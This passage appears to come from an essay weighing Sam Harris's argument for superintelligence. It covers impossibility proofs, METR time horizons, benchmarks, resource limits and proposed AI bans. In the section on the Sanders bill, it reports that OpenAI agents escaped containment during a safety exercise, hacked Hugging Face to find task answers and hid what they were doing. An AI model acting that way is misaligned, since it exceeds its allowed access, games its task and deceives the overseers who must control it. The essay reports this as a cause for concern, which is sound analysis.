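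The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our evolution makes intelligence look rare. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for only about another billion. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if the typical time matched how long a planet stays habitable. The remaining possibility is that intelligence usually takes far longer than that, and that we got lucky.

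Similar reasoning limits how many times we got lucky. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to open a series of locks by trial and error, where we hear only from those who succeed. One hard lock might take 10 hours on average and another 100, but the people who succeed spend about the same time on each hard lock, and have about that much time left at the end. So if Earth has a billion years left for life, each hard step in our evolution took about that long, and there can't have been hundreds of them.

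In the simplest model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Intelligence appeared about 80 percent of the way through Earth's habitable period. A planet that completes all the steps within its habitable period has about a 0.8ⁿ chance of finishing that early, which is 21 percent for seven hard steps and about one in five billion for a hundred. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

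This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was, so a single step could have been nearly impossible. If that step was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers don't have to repeat it. It would be an obstacle to AI only if it lay in the design of nervous systems or brains, and the octopuses and crows provide some evidence against that. The evolutionary argument therefore keeps moderate support under SSA, which is roughly what Shulman and Bostrom conclude.

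### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that people cannot feasibly build human-like AI by training it on data. They are willing to grant that thinking is a kind of computation, and so that human-like AI is possible in principle. Their objection is practical, and they quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

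They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample flawless data about how people behave in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and each behaviour is a shorter or longer string of bits. For each situation, some set of behaviours *B*ₛ counts as human-like, out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, below some maximum length, such that:

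Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is the same probability for a behaviour picked at random. This requirement is very weak, because the program only has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(*n*). The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

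Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They use a reduction to try to show that it is intractable. This standard technique involves proving that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another already known to be hard.

The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It consists of samples of inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts the 0s and 1s perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The reduction then runs:

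1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples, and repeat the process enough times to rule out bad luck.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

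"Intractable" here means NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. This belief, written P ≠ NP, is unproven, and the reduction needs a slightly stronger version of it because Ingenia's method may use randomness.

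Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed to train a system will become astronomical as the situations it must handle approach real-life complexity. They say that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks like a mind.

Even if the proof were sound, it would imply less than this. NP-hardness means no fast method solves every case of a problem, but many individual cases may be easy. It also describes how computing time grows with the length of the input, but doesn't give the time needed for any particular length. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* raises a similar objection to using complexity theory to set practical limits on AI.

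The theorem is also about imitating people. If a chess program beat every grandmaster by playing moves no human would consider, it would fail Ingenia's test, because its moves would fall outside *B*ₛ. The paper claims to cover "human(-like or -level) cognition", but its formal definition measures only how human-like a system is. Harris's argument requires only machines that are as capable as people.

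### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

The proof itself fails at step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that it first uses 𝒟 for the distribution of situations and human behaviours, and later for any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method that learns human behaviour well may be useless on the strange data in Perfect-vs-Chance, much as a child who can learn any human language may be unable to learn a cipher.

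The proof works if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every such distribution. But then it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out things computers can already do. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people. If the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, took the place of human behaviour, the proof would show that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, which they learned to do in 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

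Human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess mostly follow the rules, which excludes nearly every possible sequence of moves. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at finding some patterns than others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, have biases that suit photographs.

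A defender might cite a hard case within human behaviour, such as people encrypting messages with a secret key. No program could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, but neither could a person, so this is no obstacle to human-level AI. Guerzhoy is right that nobody has proved learning will fail, though he doesn't claim to have proved that it will succeed.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof, published his rebuttal in 2026. That year van Rooij and Guest, two of the proof's original authors, restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without addressing his objection. They wrote that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI", though they allowed that AI might mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks. In Radboud University's press release about the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with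 AI*, van Rooij said that companies "won't even be able to get close", however much they spend.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a problem for the claim that no physical process can feasibly produce creatures with human-level language. Evolution is a physical process and it produced us, so if the claim is true, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, perhaps hidden from us by a selection effect. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP.

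Van Rooij and her colleagues could reply that their theorem covers only learning from samples of behaviour, which is not how evolution worked. But engineers could try other methods too, so the theorem doesn't show what van Rooij and her colleagues claim, that there is no way to automate the creation of minds at all.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend an even stronger claim, which they first made in a 2022 book. They say that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their argument is roughly this:

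1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human minds and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep changing, depend on context and never settle into equilibrium.
3. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

They support the third step with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical player's money shrinks by about 5 percent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. Most players slowly go broke, so the average across players is a poor guide to what will happen to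 any one of them.

Machine learning offers guarantees only if future data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds in human life, so good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

But a system can succeed without a guarantee. People have no guarantee either, and they often cope with situations they have never met. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can do this "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so they accept that the brain is a physical system. So at least one physical system copes with a changing world without the adequate mathematical model that they say is impossible. They don't explain why a machine would need such a model.

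Evolution produced the brain without a model of it, and developers build chatbots without one. Both examples count against the possible reply that engineers would need such a model to copy the brain.

Landgrebe and Smith respond to two other objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that this doesn't mean training will find the right settings. The second is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. Both replies are fair, but AI doesn't have to be an exact copy of a brain.

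### What working systems settle

Systems that already work are better evidence than evolution in one respect, because their success is not a product of the selection effect. We could not have existed to ask about intelligence unless it had evolved, but we could easily have existed in a world where language models failed.

Landgrebe and Smith think people overrate this success because the tests are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. They also found that leading models could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

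Memorised solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes a model look worse than it is. A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, was designed to limit memorisation, and leading models scored only about 23 percent when it came out in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems were also longer and harder. They accept that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, and say in a footnote that language models are very effective at software engineering when people carefully review their output.

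They also predict that proper tests will show that machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes. The prediction is already false in this form. A chatbot can summarise a report written that morning, which is a sequence it has never seen, and a system that proves a new theorem produces a new sequence.

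Working systems also refute the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that AI systems built in practice fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem, which is to beat random guessing by some margin. A chatbot's reply to a question is very often something a person would say, which is almost never true of a random string of letters. This doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which is about how the required computing resources grow.

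Some stricter claims are still defensible. No fast method can learn every function from examples, assuming the usual beliefs about NP-hard problems are correct, and perhaps nobody will ever reproduce everything a human brain does. Neither claim rules out a machine that designs weapons or runs a company better than people can.

Harris's argument would fail if no machine will ever do the full range of human intellectual work. Only building a machine that does all of it would conclusively rule that out, and current systems still fall short in some areas, such as learning on the job. The impossibility arguments don't show that these shortcomings are permanent, though engineers may still fail to overcome them for more ordinary reasons, such as running out of money, data or computing power.

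## Whether technical progress will continue far enough

Even if people can build human-level AI, their current methods might not achieve it. Harris's second assumption is that people will keep improving their machines, and he thinks any rate of improvement will do. "We don't need Moore's law to continue," he says, referring to the long trend of computer chips becoming cheaper and more powerful.

Taken literally, this is a mistake, because something can improve every year forever and still never reach a fixed target.

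### Progress that never arrives

Suppose that human-level AI is 100 points above today's AI on some scale of ability. AI gains 10 points in the first year, and each later gain is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before. After *n* years the total gain is

10 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is less than 1, this never exceeds 10 / (1 − *r*), however long people wait.

| Each gain as a fraction of the last | Limit of the total gain | Years to gain 100 points |
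|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 14 |
| 0.91 | 111 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 100 | never |
| 0.8 | 50 | never |

If each year's gain is 0.9 times the previous year's, AI has gained 90 points after 22 years and 99 after 44. Everyone might reasonably think human-level AI was about to arrive, but it never would. If the ratio is 0.8, progress levels off halfway to human level.

Harris would be right if the yearly gain had some minimum size. Even a tenth of a point a year adds up to 100 points in a thousand years. Gains that shrink towards zero can also be enough if they shrink slowly. If AI gains 10 points in the first year, 10/2 in the second, 10/3 in the third and so on, the total has no limit, but it takes more than 12,000 years to reach 100.

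So the argument needs a stronger premise, that all future gains together will exceed the remaining distance to the human level. Harris argues that people will keep trying to improve AI because intelligence is so valuable. That is a good reason to expect continued effort, but effort can bring smaller and smaller returns.

The example also assumes a scale on which every point is worth the same. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody can say whether going from 40 to 50 percent on a test is as big an improvement as going from 80 to 90. Progress across the same series of models might seem to speed up on one measure and slow down on another.

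The choice of scale can change the shape of a progress graph, but it doesn't affect whether a machine ever reaches the human level. A machine that can do everything a person can has reached that level on any scale that ranks systems in the same order. Whether a graph is flattening or steepening is therefore only weak evidence about whether progress will stop short. It also helps to look at what drives the gains.

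### What progress runs on

Developers improve AI largely by using more computation, both to train a network and to let it work longer on each answer. This takes chips, electricity and money. Developers also need training data, and better algorithms to get more out of the same computation.

Chips face physical limits, because transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and tightly packed ones are hard to cool. For now, companies can compensate by buying more chips, if manufacturers can make the parts. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of available memory-chip capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). If AI took all the rest, its share would only roughly double, and any further growth would require manufacturers to produce more memory chips.

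The world has enough electricity for AI for now, though particular places might run short. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency expects this to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, roughly 3 percent of the world's electricity, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). But grid connections and power equipment are slow to arrive, and developers have planned far more projects in Texas and Northern Virginia than the grids there can support.

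Spending seems to be the input whose growth will have to slow first. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of up to $740 billion in 2026. That was about 80 percent more than the roughly $410 billion they had spent the year before. Six more increases of that size would take their spending to $25 trillion in 2032, about a fifth of what the world economy now produces in a year. Investors would be unlikely to pay that much unless AI had already transformed the economy. Progress would continue if spending grew more slowly, since even a fixed budget buys better chips over time, but it would lose one of the reasons it has recently been so fast.

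Data is limited too, because people have written only so much text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that if trends continued, developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have partly got round this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This doesn't need more human text, but it does need problems whose answers can be checked.

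Algorithms are not close to any known limit. Any task requires some minimum amount of computation, but the example of the brain suggests that today's methods are far from the minimum for learning. A person learns to talk and reason from well under a billion words, while developers train language models on trillions. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software, not hardware, was the biggest bottleneck, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If he was right, forecasts based only on chips and power stations leave out the most important input, which is also the hardest to predict.

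METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has looked most directly at whether these inputs are bringing diminishing returns, using unusual access to the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and thought most of the speed-up was probably due to AI doing AI research.

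Outsiders can't properly check how much AI R&D is accelerating at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### METR's time horizons

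METR is better known for a graph of how long a task AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, called the 50 percent time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Pay professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. Where there are no reliable times, use an estimate.
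2. Run the AI system on each task several times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the predicted chance is 50 percent.

If *t* is the human time and *h* is the horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Demanding greater reliability shortens the horizon a lot. If β is 1, for example, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours has an 80 percent horizon of less than 7.

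An AI system's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work by itself. A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

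Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. On this measure, gains have been growing.

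The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon's length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

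Human times are hardest to get for long tasks, because few people will spend a week on a test. In the version of its task suite that METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do most of the available tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

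Difficulty may also not rise by the same amount each time task length doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. He found that difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises more steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

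This evidence doesn't establish where the trend will end, because an S-shaped curve also rises almost exponentially before it levels off. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. The graph is good evidence that AI progress on these tasks hasn't begun to level off, but it can't rule out a later plateau.

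The horizon may not need to grow forever, though. Cotra points out that hardly any job is a single year-long task in the way that fixing a bug is a one-hour task. A month-long software project usually breaks down into parts that different people can work on at once. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might divide up a project while others did the parts, possibly letting them complete projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work into clean pieces might itself take two months.

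METR's tasks also leave out a lot of ordinary work. They are mostly about software, they come with clear instructions, and a computer can score most of the results. The human times are closer to what a new contractor would take than to what an employee who has worked with the same code for years would take. In follow-up work, METR found that AI performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer checked whether it passed.

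### Unfamiliar games and expert questions

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to quick learning. It puts an AI system into small game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the system has to work out both by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1 percent.

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup by November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. Astra's two scores differed by about 30 points because testers connected the model to the games differently, so a low score can partly reflect a poor setup.

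This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can do only what it has memorised. But the games are small and self-contained, and players quickly see the results of what they try. A person starting a new job may wait months to learn whether a decision was good. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system can retain what it learns for months, or cope with an environment that nobody designed to be solvable.

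Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions that specialists wrote in many academic subjects, each with a definite answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable could use tools, which probably accounts for part of the gain. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

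The exam tests whether a system can answer questions that someone else has chosen and already answered. Much of a researcher's skill is finding questions worth asking, and a system could answer every exam question correctly without being able to do that.

Both tests also have a maximum score. A model at 79 percent can gain at most another 21 points, so the scores must level off even if the models keep improving as fast as ever. A graph of the scores can therefore look like the convergence example even when the underlying ability is not converging.

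### The case that current methods will stall

The best sceptical argument is that these results all come from software, mathematics, games and exam questions, where someone can check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

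To do the full range of human work, a system would also have to choose a research direction, judge whether an argument is good and notice when a client has asked for the wrong thing. The convergence example uses a single score, but a real system has many abilities, and it isn't AGI until every essential one reaches the human level. Programming could keep improving for decades while judgement levelled off at 60 points.

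METR's November update included some tests of this. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and were worse at it than people.

The gap may be wider still in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Naam found that the time horizon for an 80 percent chance of success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's graph were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that the gap was growing, because performance on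 real work was improving more slowly than the projections.

Some of the recent speed of progress may also be temporary. Part of it comes from developers moving a growing share of their computation into reinforcement learning, which can't continue once that share nears 100 percent. If spending levels off and new human text runs out at about the same time, gains could fade quickly.

Newer results count against part of this, the claim that models' judgement has stalled. Faisal reports that on METR's test-design task, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". That isn't yet good enough to use, and METR has too few tasks of this kind for anyone to say how fast models are improving.

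Naam's comparison is a useful warning about how far benchmarks overstate present ability, but it is weaker evidence that progress is stalling. Gains on real work do not appear to be fading. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, double the 23 percent in March.

The 80 percent threshold also makes the horizons look especially short, because staff sometimes hand over work that is impossible or badly described. Naam himself discusses this objection. If 15 percent of tasks were impossible, a system would have to complete 94 percent of the others to succeed at 80 percent overall, which a human assistant might also fail to do.

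So the evidence doesn't show that current methods have begun to stall, and on checkable work it strongly suggests that they are still improving. The sceptic's more modest claim, that judgement may take much longer than programming, is still credible. Even if current methods did stall, researchers could turn to others. Chalmers notes that every approach to AI so far has proved surprisingly difficult, and that early optimism gave way to disappointment. But after each disappointment, researchers eventually found something that worked better. Progress would stop short permanently only if every later method stalled too.

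### Defeaters

Something outside the research might also stop progress. Harris thinks "something would have to destroy civilization as we know it" to stop it for good, though he also says, almost in passing, that people will build general intelligence "unless we are interrupted".

Chalmers divides his defeaters into two groups. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages. Motivational defeaters are cases where people, or the machines themselves, don't want more intelligent machines or actively prevent them. He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely, but Harris barely considers them.

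A technology can stop advancing without any disaster. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound on Concorde until 2003, then gave it up because it was expensive and noisy and few people could afford the tickets. Harris would reply that intelligence is worth far more than faster flights, and he would be right that people are unlikely to lose interest in AI through boredom or cost alone. But they could lose interest in making it more capable if they came to think that the next version might kill them.

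Shortages are harder to classify. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry between circumstances that stop people from using an ability and circumstances that mean they never had it. If electricity became too expensive for further progress, the distinction would hardly matter, since superintelligence would fail to arrive either way. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature peter out because they run short of something such as energy, though he expects foreseeable supplies to be enough for many generations of improving machines.

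Harris gives a better reason than his remark about civilisation to doubt that people will deliberately stop progress. He thinks companies and governments will see themselves as being in a winner-take-all race. If a machine does 20,000 years of work in a week, he says, being six months ahead amounts to being 500,000 years ahead. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because another country would then be more likely to build it first.

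### Pauses and bans

Since then, some American politicians have tried to do that. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a 2023 letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on AI labs to pause for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't. It also cites more recent remarks by the heads of two leading labs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

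In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Data centres are one of the inputs to AI progress, and inspectors can find a large one much more easily than a new algorithm.

Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had safety rules in place. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office. MeriTalk, a news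 site about government technology, reported that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. The agents were looking for answers to a task staff had set them, and they tried to hide what they were doing. Incidents like this could increase the motivation to prevent AI. Axios thought it unclear how much support the bill would get, and it has not become law.

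The bill defines "superintelligence" more broadly than most researchers do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which covers much of what other people call AGI. The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. *Reason* magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing AI. The same article reports that Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

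A pause in AI development would not undermine Harris's argument the way a permanent ban would. If every lab stopped for ten years and then started again, superintelligence would come later, but his prediction that it will come eventually could still be right. The same is true of a recession, a chip shortage or a war over Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. Even a century-long moratorium would only be a delay if work then resumed. Such delays could still matter a great deal to people trying to make AI safe.

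Prevention would prove Harris wrong only if it lasted. Chalmers thinks it isn't obvious that prevention could last indefinitely, and some arithmetic supports him. If a worldwide ban had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would probably collapse within 35 years, and the chance of collapse within a century would be 87 percent. But if the yearly risk started at 2 percent and then shrank by a tenth every year, the chance of the ban ever collapsing would be only about 18 percent, because small risks, like small gains, can shrink too quickly to add up to much.

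Whether the risk would fade depends partly on the resources needed to build the forbidden machine. Governments might get better at inspecting data centres and tracking chips, and countries might come to trust one another's compliance. But better algorithms would reduce the computation the machine requires. If that requirement halved every year, a project that needed a million chips at the start of the ban would need about a thousand after ten years, which would be much easier to hide.

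## Whether machines can go beyond the human level

Harris's third assumption is that humans are not at the peak of intelligence. If they were, AI might improve until it matched the best people and then stop.

There are good reasons to think machines can go beyond the human level. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can fill several buildings. Humans are also the first species on Earth to build a civilisation, so they may be only just intelligent enough to do it. McDermott doubts that superintelligence is possible, but even he thinks it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed to support a civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers agrees, and adds that evolution is unlikely to have tried anywhere near all of the enormous range of possible designs.

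### Extendible methods

A higher level of intelligence could exist without there being any way to reach it. Chalmers's second step, which he calls the extension premise, is that AI+ will follow soon after human-level AI unless a defeater intervenes. Chalmers supports it with a short argument:

1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. People will soon be able to extend that method.
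3. Extending it will produce AI+.

A method of making AI is extendible if people can easily improve the method to produce more intelligent AI. Lines 2 and 3 follow from this definition, so the argument depends on line 1.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method wouldn't produce greater intelligence. Chalmers points out that this is true of ordinary reproduction, since better sex wouldn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once an emulation behaves like the original person, making it more exact won't make it any cleverer. Emulations could still help people find an extendible method, because scientists could run them faster, modify them and experiment on them in ways that nobody could try on a living brain.

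Machine learning looks much more promising. Developers can improve the learning algorithm, enlarge the network or train it longer, and nothing in the procedure refers to the human level.

The training data might limit machines to the human level, though. A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote, and a perfect imitator of people would be no better than the people it imitates. This would be a serious obstacle if imitation were the only way to train AI, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever works. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

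McDermott objects that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that the extension premise needs only a small, finite amount of improvement. By his definitions, that means improving from the level of an average person to that of the most intelligent one. Their brains are about the same size and have the same parts, so the difference in design is probably small. It would be an odd coincidence if a method could produce a machine as good as an average engineer but, with any amount of work, could not produce one as good as von Neumann.

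### Speed, copies and quality

A machine could be better than people in several ways. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, many minds working together, and higher quality of thought.

Harris's example of a machine doing 20,000 years of work in a week is about speed. His arithmetic is roughly right, since a million weeks is about 19,000 years. The factor of a million comes from comparing electronic circuits with biochemical ones, but a mind built from faster circuits isn't necessarily faster. The brain's synapses all work at once, and a computer may need a huge number of steps to do what they do in a moment. On Carlsmith's central estimate, matching one brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so running it a million times faster would take 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about a million H100 chips in perfect coordination. In practice, the chips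 would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

Smaller speed-ups are already common. A chatbot can read a long report in seconds. But the rest of the world doesn't speed up with the machine. If Harris's imaginary researchers were biologists, they would have 19,000 years to think but only one week to grow cells. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes the general rule from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes faster and the remaining tenth doesn't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Making the nine-tenths a million times faster, rather than a thousand, makes almost no difference to the overall speed.

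Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years with hundreds of geniuses. He thinks it would be about as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. But he overlooks the project's physical work, which included building enormous factories to produce uranium and plutonium. Fast thinking could not have produced these materials in a second. The example works better for mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking.

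The ability to be copied is perhaps a more practical advantage. Training one surgeon or engineer takes decades, but once developers have trained an AI system, they can run as many copies as their chips allow. A million H100s could in principle run a million human-speed minds instead of one very fast one. However, identical copies tend to share blind spots, so a million of them may be much less useful than a million different experts.

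Higher quality means having ideas that people wouldn't have, no matter how many of them worked on the problem or for how long. A dog wouldn't learn calculus even if it had 19,000 years. Chalmers has this kind of difference in mind when he defines AI++, and it is the hardest kind to demonstrate in advance.

### Whether intelligence has a scale

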